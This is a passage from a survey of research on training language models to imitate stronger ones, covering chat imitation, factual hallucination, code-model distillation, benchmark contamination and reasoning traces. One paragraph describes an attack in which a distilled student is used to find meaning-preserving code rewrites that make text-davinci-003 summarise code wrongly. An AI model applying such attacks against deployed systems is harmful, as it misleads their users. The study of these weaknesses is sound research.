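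On Natural Questions, the 7B model started 14 points behind ChatGPT. Training on the targeted data narrowed the gap to 9 points, while training on the broad data widened it to 21. The 13B model started 11 points behind and ended 4 points behind with targeted data and 16 behind with broad data. The broad data widened the gap by about half for both models.

The targeted data probably taught the students to produce facts they already had, in the short form needed to score well on the test. It is less likely to have given them ChatGPT's knowledge, because 6,000 questions can contain only a tiny part of what the test covers. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected text, so a model trained to chat may also lose points for its phrasing. The researchers suspected such a conflict between conversational training and the benchmarks. The table therefore probably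 exaggerates both how much knowledge the targeted data added and how much the broad data destroyed.

The summaries are an exception to the paper's main claim. Broad data closed 37% of the gap for the smaller model, nearly as much as targeted data did, although the paper reports that broad imitation improved no benchmark. But ROUGE-1 counts shared words, so a student could score higher by copying the length and form of a good summary. The improvement is therefore compatible with the view that the students mainly learned style.

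### The Berkeley group's explanation

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning teaches it to use them. ChatGPT had learned more from its pretraining than LLaMA had. LLaMA's pretraining used about a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as the largest imitation set, so they thought it unreasonable to expect imitation to make up the difference. Broadly matching ChatGPT would take either a far larger and more varied collection of its answers or a better base model, which they thought more promising.

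They also suggested that imitating a stronger model could make a student less truthful. Suppose the teacher can correctly name the founder of some obscure company and the student can't. Fine-tuning still rewards the student for writing the name. The student can't work out the name from its earlier training, but it can learn to answer questions of this kind with a confident name. It then guesses when it should answer "I don't know." John Schulman, then at OpenAI, had made this argument earlier in 2023. On this view, the more the teacher's knowledge exceeds the student's, the more its answers may harm the student's truthfulness.

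The experiments had limits, several of which the group acknowledged. ChatGPT's training data might have included some of the test questions, which would have inflated its scores and its lead over the students. The group trained the students only by fine-tuning on text, without reinforcement learning, and collected the data with simple methods. The base models were small and weak by later standards, and the paper used their size as a measure of their quality. Its conclusion applies to students that start far behind their teachers, and the group expected imitation to work well for a developer whose base model was as good as the teacher's.

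The conference version was worded more mildly than the version of May 2023. The earlier abstract called imitation "a false promise" and said that, with current methods, only an unwieldy amount of data or a better base model could close the gap. The conference version kept the title but acknowledged that imitation is useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs, and it claimed only that more imitation data would not be enough to close the gap. It also added a test of school mathematics, which gave the same flat result as the other benchmarks, so the change was in emphasis.

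The flat scores don't necessarily show a failure specific to imitation. Zheng and colleagues observed that MMLU and similar tests can hardly distinguish chat models from their base models, even though people strongly prefer the chat models. They took this as a weakness of the tests, which don't measure whether a model can follow instructions or hold a conversation. If so, the copies of ChatGPT had improved in ways the benchmarks missed. Fine-tuning on answers written by people might have left the scores just as flat, but the Berkeley group did not run that comparison.

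### Richer answers

Within weeks, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft replied with *Orca* (2023), which argued that the conditions for broad imitation, a large and varied set of high-quality answers, were within reach. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, about sixty times as many as the Berkeley group had used. They also changed the answers by asking the teacher models to explain them, often step by step, so the student could learn how the teachers reached their conclusions. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna 13B and about the same as ChatGPT, but well below GPT-4.

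Orca showed that imitation can raise benchmark scores, even with the same base model as the imitation models whose scores stayed flat. It does not show whether the improvement came from the explanations or from the much larger quantity of data. It is also weak evidence about factual knowledge, because Big-Bench Hard mostly tests reasoning about information in the question.

Later work supports the idea that style and reasoning improve at different rates, so a student model can look fully trained while its reasoning is still improving. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Raghavendra and co-authors, in which formatting and style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples while reasoning continued to improve with more data.

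The line between style and ability is less clear than the Berkeley paper implied, because a habit of style can improve the answers themselves. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that base models often give a direct and sometimes wrong answer. Shifting a few words towards those of a chat model, such as opening with "To find", led the base model to work through the problem in order and get the right answer more consistently.

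In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. Of these solutions, 22,222 had the right final answer and 25,778 had a wrong one. The researchers then took several student models and fine-tuned one copy of each on the solutions with right answers and another copy on those with wrong answers. Averaged over the students and five mathematics benchmarks, training on wrong answers produced 94.7% of the gain from training on right ones.

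The students were not memorising the mistakes. A student with 4 billion weights, trained only on wrong solutions, then solved 34.6% of the same problems, up from about 13% before training. The number of different problems hardly mattered, since 500 problems with many solutions each worked about as well as 16,000 with a few each. Students improved even when they trained only on problems they could already solve. Yu and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from learning how to organise a long solution, using knowledge the student already had.

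Correctness may still matter. A solution with a wrong final answer can consist mostly of sound steps, and the teacher was about as small as its students, so it had little extra knowledge to pass on. The result fits the Berkeley explanation well but undermines the pessimism drawn from it. Fine-tuning brought out abilities learned in pretraining, and these newer base models had learned a great deal. The same training also raised scores on general and scientific questions. The 4-billion-weight student's average on two such tests and one programming test rose from 27.4% to 37.3% after training on right solutions and to 38.9% after training on wrong ones.

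*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the same explanation more exact. It measures how much information must be added to a model for it to perform a task well, as the length of the shortest program that achieves this. After pretraining alone, strong performance was possible but often required a program of megabytes or gigabytes, whereas after later training less than a kilobyte was enough. So the ability comes from pretraining, but imitation that makes it easier to access can still be a substantial practical gain.

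### Facts and hallucination

The finding about factual knowledge has held up better. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the 2023 pattern with Alpaca's data and a newer base model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. After fine-tuning on 15,000 of the Alpaca examples, the share of answers that an AI judge preferred rose from 38.8% to 50.5%. Accuracy on a separate set of factual questions fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, which was 7.4 points below the highest accuracy any run reached during training.

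Their more controlled experiment traced the loss to learning new facts. They sorted factual questions into those the base model reliably answered correctly and those it never did, trained on 8,000 of each, and tested on other questions whose answers the base model had known. Accuracy first rose to 93% as the model learned the format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning on new facts quickly damages a model's knowledge of old ones, while the new facts take longer to learn. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that even a small amount of new material can do marked harm if all the training examples for one type of knowledge are new.

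Kaplan and colleagues doubt that learned guessing is the main cause. They trained models on invented facts about which country a place is in, giving the places either city-like names such as "Bergadena" or random codes. Both kinds of fact were equally new to the models, so learning to guess should have done similar harm in both cases. With a million new facts, the city-like names lowered the model's score on real places by up to 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4. The researchers concluded that new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

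There is also good evidence that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on answers to general requests and varied only the share of facts in those answers that the base model could recall. All the training sets contained the same number of refusals. They asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people, many of them obscure. The model trained on known facts declined 214 times, and Wikipedia supported 52% of the claims in its remaining answers. The model trained on unknown facts declined 4 times, and Wikipedia supported only 39% of its claims. People originally wrote the training answers, so the effect doesn't depend on having an AI teacher. But a teacher that knows far more than its student would supply more facts that the student doesn't know.

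Both mechanisms may operate at once, and the way a model is trained affects how much damage they do. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the drop from the peak on Alpaca's data to 1.7 points by also penalising the student for drifting away from an earlier version of itself, and this did not lower the judge's preference for the student. Their theory also predicts more forgetting when each training step is larger. The learning rate sets the size of these steps, and the rate given in the Berkeley paper is 40 times as high as theirs. If that figure is right, the high learning rate may account for some of the knowledge that the 2023 students lost.

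Students of modern reasoning models have the same weakness. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open-weight models on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested them on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. R1 itself did better on both than DeepSeek-V3, the company's model without this reasoning training. Its students did worse on average than the models they started from:

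| Student | Average before distillation | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 35.2% | 25.6% | −9.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 34.7% | 31.9% | −2.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 36.9% | 35.2% | −1.7 |
| Llama 70B | 48.0% | 46.0% | −2.0 |

R1 averaged 53.8%, so distillation widened the smallest student's gap to its teacher by 52%. Broad imitation widened the 7B model's gap on Natural Questions by almost exactly the same proportion in 2023. The larger students lost much less. The distilled students had copied the appearance of careful reasoning, but some repeated the same faulty idea in different words or gave a final answer that didn't follow from their reasoning. Yao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to these failures.

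*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also found more hallucination in models distilled from R1, on three benchmarks. Unlike Yao and colleagues, it found that R1 itself hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3, so the effect of reinforcement learning on truthfulness is less settled than the effect of distillation.

Access to a teacher's probabilities may help, though an imitator seldom has it. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) found that students trained on these probabilities usually wrote summaries more faithful to the source article than students fine-tuned on text alone. The study tested whether models stick to a given document, not whether they know facts, but its results suggest that some of the harm comes from treating each word in the training text as certain.

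### Which conclusions of 2023 still stand

The warning about ratings still holds, because Kaplan and colleagues got higher ratings and lower factual accuracy from the same training run. To show that a copy matches its teacher in chat, researchers need to test the copy's knowledge and abilities and report the base model's score on the same tests.

A modest set of general conversations is still a poor way to copy a teacher's factual knowledge. Newer and larger base models lose less when they learn from a stronger model, but none of the studies above shows that ordinary fine-tuning on broad data gives a student most of its teacher's knowledge.

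Imitation left reasoning and problem-solving almost unchanged in LLaMA models trained on about 100,000 assorted chats, but this no longer holds as a general rule. Orca had already weakened that generalization by June 2023, and student models built on better base models now gain a great deal from a teacher's worked solutions, even from some that are wrong.

The advice to improve base models instead of imitating was sound for researchers in 2023, but the two approaches have turned out to work together. Other companies have since released much stronger open-weight models for imitators to start from. The Berkeley group had warned that companies relying on special fine-tuning data would be easier to copy than companies with better base models. How much an imitator can gain today therefore depends on how much of the teacher's advantage is already in the student's base model and can be brought out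 by training.

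## Imitation models for short programs

In 2023, while general-purpose imitations of ChatGPT were failing to improve on HumanEval, several groups trained student models only on programming tasks and reported large gains on it. Both kinds of model are now obsolete, but researchers have since rechecked many of the programming results, which gives a fair idea of how much of the gain was real.

### Copying three narrow skills

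Li and colleagues used text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that had also generated Alpaca's training data, as their teacher. Their students were CodeT5, with 220 million weights, and CodeBERT, with 125 million, both very small even then. The researchers sent the teacher about 2,000 requests to write Python from a description, 10,000 to translate functions from Java to C#, and 8,000 to summarise a function in one sentence.

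The researchers queried the teacher in three ways. A zero-shot query contained only the task. An in-context query first showed the teacher a few solved examples. A chain-of-thought query asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a second query then used that reasoning to get the final answer. In-context queries worked best for translation and summaries, and for translation they raised the CodeT5 student's score from 36 to 72. Chain-of-thought queries helped only with writing code, and only slightly (24.8 against 23.7). The researchers read 150 chain-of-thought replies for each task and found meaningful reasoning in 13 for writing code and 7 for summaries.

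A simple filter then discarded summaries that were too short or too long, and programs rejected by a parser, which checks a program's grammar without running it. The parser rejected 2% to 5% of the Python and 21% to 29% of the translations. Many of those translations may have been sound, since the parser also rejected 17% of the reference answers.

The table gives the results for CodeT5. The "public answers" column shows the control results, from the same model trained on an equal number of answers from existing public collections.

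| Skill | CodeT5 before training | Trained on public answers | Trained on the teacher's answers | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python | 1.4 | 11.5 | 24.8 | 27.5 | 90% |
| Java to C# | 4.4 | 27.2 | 72.2 | 69.2 | 105% |
| Summarising code | 3.8 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 12.9 | 153% |

Li and colleagues reported that their imitation models beat the teacher by 10.33% on average. That average seems to come from the CodeT5 models, mostly from their summaries, which scored 37% higher than the teacher's. The CodeT5 models scored 4% higher than the teacher on translation and 10% lower on writing Python. The CodeBERT models averaged about 8% below the teacher.

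The summary scores are weak evidence that a student was better than its teacher. They measure overlap in wording with human-written summaries, which were often very short. For one function, the human-written summary was "Patch a resource". The teacher's summary scored worse, although its full sentence was more informative and also mentioned the access check and the updated data.

Li and colleagues scored the programs with CodeBLEU, which averages four measures of similarity to a reference program. Two compare wording, one compares grammatical structure, and one compares how data pass between variables. The researchers did not run the programs, so the scores share the weakness of any comparison with a reference text, as they acknowledge. The translation result shows only that the student's C# was slightly more similar to the reference than the teacher's was, not that it worked more often.

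For writing Python and translating, the teacher's answers helped more than twice as much as the public answers used as a control, so the teacher contributed something that the public data did not. For summaries, the two helped almost equally. But the public answers were at a disadvantage because they came from different collections than the test questions. When CodeT5 trained on data from the same collections as the test, it scored 24.2 on Python, about the same as with the teacher's answers. On translation it scored 84.3, well above its score with the teacher's answers.

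Li and colleagues also used a student to attack its teacher. They looked inside the student to find which tokens of a program most affected its summary, then rewrote those tokens without changing what the program did, for example by replacing x with x*x/x. Of up to 90 such rewrites, 9.5% made text-davinci-003 give a wrong summary every time, compared with 1.1% for the best earlier method. Even a rough copy of a proprietary model can apparently reveal weaknesses in the original, which an attacker can't look inside.

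### Making the training tasks

Li and colleagues took their questions from existing collections. Later groups had a model write both the tasks and the answers, and much of their work went into getting better tasks.

Code Alpaca, which Sahil Chaudhary released in 2023, applied Alpaca's method to programming. Starting from 21 seed tasks, an OpenAI model generated about 20,000 more using Self-Instruct. A typical task asks for a database query that finds every item in the category "clothes".

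Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, started from Code Alpaca and made its tasks harder in rounds, a method called Evol-Instruct. They prompted GPT-3.5 to "increase the difficulty of the given programming test question a bit" in one of five ways:

- add a constraint
- replace a common requirement with a rarer one
- require more steps of reasoning
- include faulty code as a distraction
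- set stricter limits on time or memory

After one round, the clothes query also had to exclude Nike. The second round limited prices to between 100 and 500, and the third required red or blue items, sorted newest first, with no more than ten results. GPT-3.5 then answered the harder tasks. Scores peaked after three rounds, when the training set contained about 78,000 examples.

Each round added examples as well as difficulty. To separate the two effects, Luo and colleagues trained copies of StarCoder, an open-weight code model with 15 billion weights, on about 19,000 tasks from each round. StarCoder scored 45.7% on HumanEval when trained on the original Code Alpaca tasks, 56.1% when trained on tasks from the first round, and between 51% and 54% when trained on tasks from any later round. A single round of rewriting therefore provided all of the benefit from difficulty alone, and later rounds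 helped mainly when their tasks were added to the earlier ones.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Magicoder*, objected that both methods depend on a handful of seeds and rules, so the tasks stay within the narrow range that the model tends to write. Their alternative, OSS-Instruct, starts from real code. They took 1 to 15 consecutive lines at random from a public source file, showed them to GPT-3.5 and asked for a self-contained programming problem inspired by the snippet, with a correct solution. GPT-3.5 turned one snippet, a single shell command that ran a script called makeErrorFile.py on a dataset, into a task to write a program that generates an error file from a dataset. It turned another, three import lines including one for a library that simulates electric motors, into a task to train an agent to control a motor. The researchers collected 80,000 snippets and kept about 75,000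 problems.

The flawed examples also stayed in the training data. Removing about 7,000 examples with unfinished code lowered the student's score on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with stricter tests, from 55.5% to 54.9%.

### How close the students came

A comparison between a student model and its teacher is reliable only if the teacher's score is. Luo and colleagues reported that their training raised StarCoder's score on HumanEval from 33.6% to 57.3%. Their main table gives ChatGPT 48.1%, a figure from OpenAI, which means the training closed 163% of the gap between StarCoder and ChatGPT. But they also cite a score of 73.2% from a later test of ChatGPT through its API, which reduces the share to 60%.

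Comparing scores is safer when they all come from one source, so the next table uses figures that Wei and colleagues took from the leaderboard of EvalPlus, the project behind HumanEval+. The teacher is GPT-3.5 Turbo as of November 2023, which scored 72.6% on HumanEval. MBPP is a similar benchmark of short Python problems that crowd workers wrote.

| Student and base model | HumanEval, before and after | Share of the gap closed | Share on HumanEval+ | Share on MBPP |
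|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder 15B, from StarCoder | 34.1% → 51.9% | 46% | 43% | 26% |
| Magicoder 7B, from Code Llama | 37.8% → 60.4% | 65% | 67% | 27% |
| Magicoder 6.7B, from DeepSeek-Coder | 47.6% → 66.5% | 76% | 79% | 45% |
| WizardCoder 34B, from Code Llama | 51.8% → 73.2% | 103% | 94% | 41% |

These gains are large, and they hold up on HumanEval+, a stricter benchmark that averages about 775 tests per problem. Every model scored lower on it, but the teacher did too, so their shares of the teacher's score hardly changed.

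Gains on HumanEval don't carry over fully to other problems. On MBPP, the imitation models closed between a quarter and a little under half of the gap with the stronger model. Magicoder 7B gained 22.6 points on HumanEval but only 1.9 (from 28.0% to 29.9%) on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science tasks. When people claimed in 2023 that an open model had matched ChatGPT at programming, they usually meant on HumanEval.

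Wei and colleagues also trained Magicoder 7B further on 110,000 Evol-Instruct tasks from GPT-4. This version scored 70.7% on HumanEval. On HumanEval+ it scored 66.5%, compared with 65.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they presented it as a 7-billion-parameter model that had overtaken ChatGPT. However, part of its training data came from GPT-4, a stronger model than ChatGPT. It closed about 69% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo.

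Li, Chen and Lei (2024), in *AutoCoder*, reported 90.9% on HumanEval for a model with 33 billion weights, against 90.2% for both its teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4o. They argued that a student normally can't beat its teacher because it also learns the teacher's mistakes, so they tried to remove those mistakes by running the code. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a problem, a solution and some tests. A separate program ran the code and returned any error message, and GPT-4 Turbo tried again, up to seven times. If the code still failed, they discarded the example. Once the student did better than the teacher on held-out examples, it replaced the teacher and generated its own training data.

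The difference between 90.9% and 90.2% on HumanEval is one problem out of 164. On HumanEval+, AutoCoder dropped to 78%, so about 21 of the 149 programs that had passed were wrong. An earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo lost only 3.7 points between the same two tests, falling from 85.4% to 81.7%. AutoCoder's base model, DeepSeek-Coder 33B, had scored 43.3% on HumanEval+, so AutoCoder still closed about 90% of the gap to that earlier version. Assuming its training data were clean, AutoCoder came close to its teacher on short problems but did not overtake it.

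### How much the teacher contributed

In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) came close to testing whether a proprietary teacher was necessary. They started from StarCoder, as WizardCoder had, but avoided OpenAI's outputs, partly because OpenAI's terms forbid using them to build competing models. They trained on 5,000 commits (programmers' changes to code, each with a short message describing it) and about 8,600 dialogues written by volunteers.

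The OctoCoder model scored 46.2% on HumanEval, up from 33.6%. WizardCoder reached 57.3%, so OctoCoder achieved a little over half of WizardCoder's gain with no proprietary teacher and about a sixth as many examples. It also slightly outscored the StarCoder student trained on Code Alpaca alone (45.7%). The simplest form of imitation thus raised the score no more than a modest amount of free human data did, and WizardCoder's advantage came from the harder tasks.

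That advantage also did not extend to repairing code. Muennighoff and colleagues extended HumanEval to six programming languages and added two tasks, repairing a buggy function and explaining what a function does. Averaged over the languages, WizardCoder beat OctoCoder at writing code (40.1% to 35.5%) and explaining it (27.5% to 24.5%), but OctoCoder did better at repairs (27.0% to 25.7%). About a fifth of the commits in OctoCoder's training data were bug fixes.

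A weaker teacher often produced nearly as good a student as a strong one. Luo and colleagues repeated their procedure on the 34-billion-weight Code Llama with three teachers. The student trained by GPT-4 scored 73.8% and the one trained by GPT-3.5 scored 73.2%, although GPT-4 was 15 points better than GPT-3.5. When the teacher was another version of Code Llama of the same size, the student scored 70.1%, a gain about 85% as large as the one from GPT-3.5. The researchers had first fine-tuned that teacher on Code Alpaca, which brought in some of OpenAI's influence, so this isn't quite a case of a model teaching itself.

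In a more extreme case, Wei and colleagues had Mixtral, an open-weight model that scored 39.6% on HumanEval+, write 20,000 OSS-Instruct problems and solutions. Training on these raised a Code Llama student's score from 34.1% to 55.5%, 16 points above its teacher's and equal to that of the student trained on 75,000 GPT-3.5 examples. The share of the gap closed would be 389%, which suggests that the measure no longer describes anything like copying.

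They suggest two explanations. The training may have brought out abilities that Code Llama already had from pretraining. Alternatively, the teacher's solutions may be better than its test score would predict, because inventing a problem around a piece of working code is easier than solving a given problem.

Even so, the student's gains depended on the kind of code it trained on. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Code Llama on 75,000 human-written functions, each paired with its descriptive comment, from the same collection of source files as the snippets. The format closely resembled HumanEval's, yet the model's HumanEval score stayed at 34.1%, and its average on six other programming languages fell from 29.6% to 24.1%. Comments in real code are often vague or out of date, so a model that trains on them learns only a loose connection between a request and a program. This evidence suggests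 that a teacher helps by supplying many clear requests with answers that match them.

### Contaminated training sets

All of these scores are reliable only if the students had not seen the test. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and a model that writes thousands of short Python tasks may well reproduce some of its problems. The developers checked for this. Wei and colleagues, for instance, removed training examples that contained exact text from HumanEval, and found 9 in their own set and 89 in the GPT-4 set. But a search for exact text misses a problem with the same solution and slightly different wording.

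In *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) used a looser comparison. They broke every problem into short runs of consecutive words, found the training example that shared the most runs with each HumanEval problem, and averaged this overlap across the benchmark. Most public training sets overlapped by around 5%. Magicoder-Evol-Instruct, the GPT-4 set used for Magicoder, overlapped by 43.2%, and Code-Feedback, another popular set, by 30.5%. Both contained problems almost identical to HumanEval problems.

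The researchers then removed the overlapping examples and trained the same base model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, on each set before and after cleaning. They also tested the students on LiveCodeBench, which is continually updated with new problems from programming contests, so it includes problems that a student can't have trained on if they appeared after its training data.

| Training set | Overlap with HumanEval | Examples removed | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
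|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codefuse-Evol-Instruct | 8.9% → 4.8% | 0.7% | 61.0% → 59.1% | 53.7% → 53.7% | 13.5% → 12.3% |
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct | 43.2% → 4.9% | 2.8% | 68.3% → 65.9% | 64.0% → 59.8% | 15.3% → 13.0% |
| Code-Feedback | 30.5% → 4.6% | 3.4% | 64.0% → 56.7% | 57.3% → 51.8% | 13.8% → 14.8% |

Code-Feedback is the clearest case, because removing 3.4% of its examples lowered the student's score by 7.3 points on HumanEval but raised it by a point on new problems, as one would expect if the student had memorised answers. The result for Magicoder-Evol-Instruct is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues say that LiveCodeBench scores barely changed after cleaning, but the student trained on this dataset lost 2.3 points there, about as many as on HumanEval and a much larger fraction of its score. Perhaps the cleaning also removed some useful examples, or perhaps scores vary by a couple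 of points between training runs.

The students kept most of their gain after leaked problems were removed from their training data. The study doesn't give a HumanEval score for Llama 3 before training, but the same base model scored 30.5% after training on Code Alpaca, the weakest set. Measured from that score, the student trained on Code-Feedback kept 78% of its gain after the cleaning, and the other two kept 94%. These figures may be too high, because Wang and colleagues suspected that the cleaning had missed some leaked problems.

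Contamination does undermine the closest comparisons. The version of Magicoder that narrowly beat ChatGPT had trained on Magicoder-Evol-Instruct, and AutoCoder's developers built their training data partly from code in the same set, which they believed was already clean. They removed another 113 examples that resembled benchmark problems, but only where the code was at least 90% the same. AutoCoder's claim to have beaten GPT-4o depends on one problem out of 164, so a few leaked problems would be enough to account for it. The results for the basic Magicoder models in the earlier table are more reliable, because those models trained only on OSS-Instruct data, in which Wang and colleagues did not find unusual overlap.

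### New problems

The ranking of the training sets also changed on LiveCodeBench's new problems. After cleaning, Magicoder-Evol-Instruct still produced the best HumanEval score in the comparison, 65.9%, but only 13.0% on LiveCodeBench. Wang and colleagues built a rival set, XCoder, by selecting 80,000 existing examples for difficulty, variety and solutions that passed automatically written tests. The student trained on it scored 57.3% on HumanEval and 16.8% on LiveCodeBench. The student trained on Code Alpaca solved 30.5% of HumanEval and none of the new problems. Lower scores are expected on LiveCodeBench because it is much harder, but a training set that does better than another on HumanEval and worse on LiveCodeBench has probably fitted its student to HumanEval's style of problem.

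*OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, shows the same split on a larger scale. The team combined the three recipes, Self-Instruct, Evol-Instruct and OSS-Instruct, to make 5 million problems with solutions. Their teacher model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, whose weights are public, so this is distillation but not imitation of a proprietary model. They compared their student models with the instruction-tuned versions that Meta and Alibaba had made from the same base models.

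| Base model | HumanEval, developer's version | HumanEval, Nvidia's student | LiveCodeBench, developer's version | LiveCodeBench, Nvidia's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.3% | 51.8% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.0% | 68.9% | 13.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 78.7% | 19.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 70.7% | 78.7% | 14.6% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 88.4% | 87.8% | 32.3% | 39.7% |

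The two smallest Llama students did about 20 points better than Meta's versions on HumanEval but no better on contest problems. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that contest problems may need a model with more than 7 billion weights, but their 1.5-billion-weight Qwen student beat Alibaba's version by 11 points on these problems, which counts against this explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder was heavily pretrained on code, while the Llama models are general ones, so the difference is more likely due to the base model's pretraining than to its size. The 7-billion-weight Qwen student gained 7 points on LiveCodeBench but nothing on HumanEval. By 2025, HumanEval was too easy to show whether training on a teacher's code had helped a good base model.

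The same study gives further evidence that many of the teacher's answers need not be right. The researchers had the teacher write tests for its own solutions and trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 500,000 solutions that failed every test. It scored 80.0% on HumanEval, compared with 83.1% after training on solutions that passed every test. Some of the tests were wrong, so not all of the failed solutions were bad, but the result still resembles Yu and colleagues' result with wrong answers in mathematics.

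### What the training costs a code model

The benchmarks above all test whether a model can write a program from a description. Programmers also use models to fill gaps in existing code, as when an editor suggests a missing line. Base models for code learn this skill, called infilling, in pretraining. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that instruction tuning, or fine-tuning on requests and answers, usually damages it.

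One study compared base models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families with the versions their developers had tuned to follow instructions. On 17,720 gaps in code from four programming languages, the tuned Qwen 32B filled 57.4% correctly, compared with 69.7% for its base model. For DeepSeek-Coder 33B, the score fell from 64.3% to 11.0% after tuning. The tuned models did better than their base models at completing a function from a written description, nearly always by at least a few points.

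Much of the loss comes from models writing more code than the task requires. The researchers read 50 failed answers from each of several models. On one infilling test, 94% of the failed answers from the tuned DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B contained unrequested code, compared with 42% for its base model. A model that has learned to answer requests with a complete program tends to write one even when only a single line is missing.

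Alibaba and DeepSeek did not publish their tuning data, so Chang and colleagues also ran the experiment with Magicoder's two training sets, which came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on the first and then on the second. The average of its three infilling scores fell from 66% to 64%, a smaller loss than in Alibaba's own tuned version, which averaged 61%. Other abilities changed a lot, in ways that testing only on HumanEval would miss. The model got much better at completing methods inside a class (35.9% to 59.3%) and much worse at BigCodeBench's completion tasks, which require combining functions from many libraries (39.7% to 27.9%).

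### Why HumanEval stayed flat for the chat students

Unlike the chat students of Gudibande and colleagues, the students that improved were trained almost entirely on programming tasks and started from base models that had already been trained on a lot of code. No study has varied these two factors independently, but there is evidence on each.

The base model probably matters more. Muennighoff and colleagues tried several kinds of human and synthetic data on StarCoder and found that all of them improved its coding by similar amounts. One of the sets was ordinary chat, with code in only 2.5% of the examples, less than in the Berkeley group's mixture. A model that has learned to program in pretraining can therefore apparently benefit from data that did not help LLaMA.

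Researchers have trained three base models on Magicoder's 75,000 GPT-3.5 examples. On HumanEval, Code Llama 7B reached 60.4%, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B reached 66.5%, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, in the experiment by Chang and colleagues, reached 78.0%. Qwen had scored higher still, 81.7%, after only 5% of the examples, fewer than 4,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the examples, scored 72.6%, so Qwen can't have copied all of its ability from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qwen may have seen HumanEval problems in pretraining, but it also beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on the stricter tests, by 75.6% to 65.9%. The simplest explanation is that Qwen could already program and needed only a few thousand examples to learn how to answer.

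Targeted data still help once the base model is good enough. Training on harder tasks raised StarCoder's score by about ten points, and clear requests with matching answers helped Code Llama, while raw functions with comments did not. Neither kind of data could make up for skills that the base model lacked. Training on GPT-3.5's examples raised the share of 300 contest problems that Code Llama 7B solved from 2.3% to 7.3%, but it solved only one of the 60 hardest, up from none.

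## Copying step-by-step reasoning for contest programming

Models trained on GPT-3.5's output learned from tasks paired with finished programs. Reasoning models gave other models more to learn from, because their traces show them trying ideas, testing them and dropping the ones that fail. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with its traces visible, along with six smaller models fine-tuned on its output. The best of the six solved more than half of the recent contest problems in LiveCodeBench.

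### What a trace adds to an answer

A typical contest problem is to count the blocks of adjacent numbers that add up to k in a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers, some of them negative. An answer-only example pairs this problem with a program of about ten lines. The program goes through the list once, keeps a running total, and counts at each position how many earlier totals were k smaller. It is correct, but nothing in it explains why running totals are the right approach or why simpler approaches fail.

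A trace for the same problem might go like this:

1. Adding up every block would work, but there are about 20 billion blocks, far too many for the time limit.
2. A faster idea is to slide a window along the list and drop numbers from its left end whenever the sum exceeds k. A small test breaks this. With the list [4, −1] and k = 3, the window drops the 4 for being too large and never finds that 4 − 1 = 3.
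3. Negative numbers are the trouble, so the window has to go. The sum of any block is a later running total minus an earlier one. For [4, −1] the totals are 0, 4 and 3, and 3 − 0 = 3 gives the one correct block.
4. The program follows.

The training procedure stays the same, except that the loss now also covers the tokens of the trace. The student learns to predict many small steps, each easier than going directly from the problem statement to running totals. On a new problem, it generates its own trace before writing the program, and each token adds another round of computation. Traces also contain examples of recovering from mistakes, which polished answers usually lack.

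Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested how much the reasoning steps matter. They fine-tuned a student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 4,618 correct solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. This raised the student's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. When they deleted all the reasoning steps and trained the student only on the final solutions, which still included a step-by-step explanation, it averaged 49.5%, lower than before fine-tuning. Putting the reasoning steps in random order also removed the gain (56.1%).

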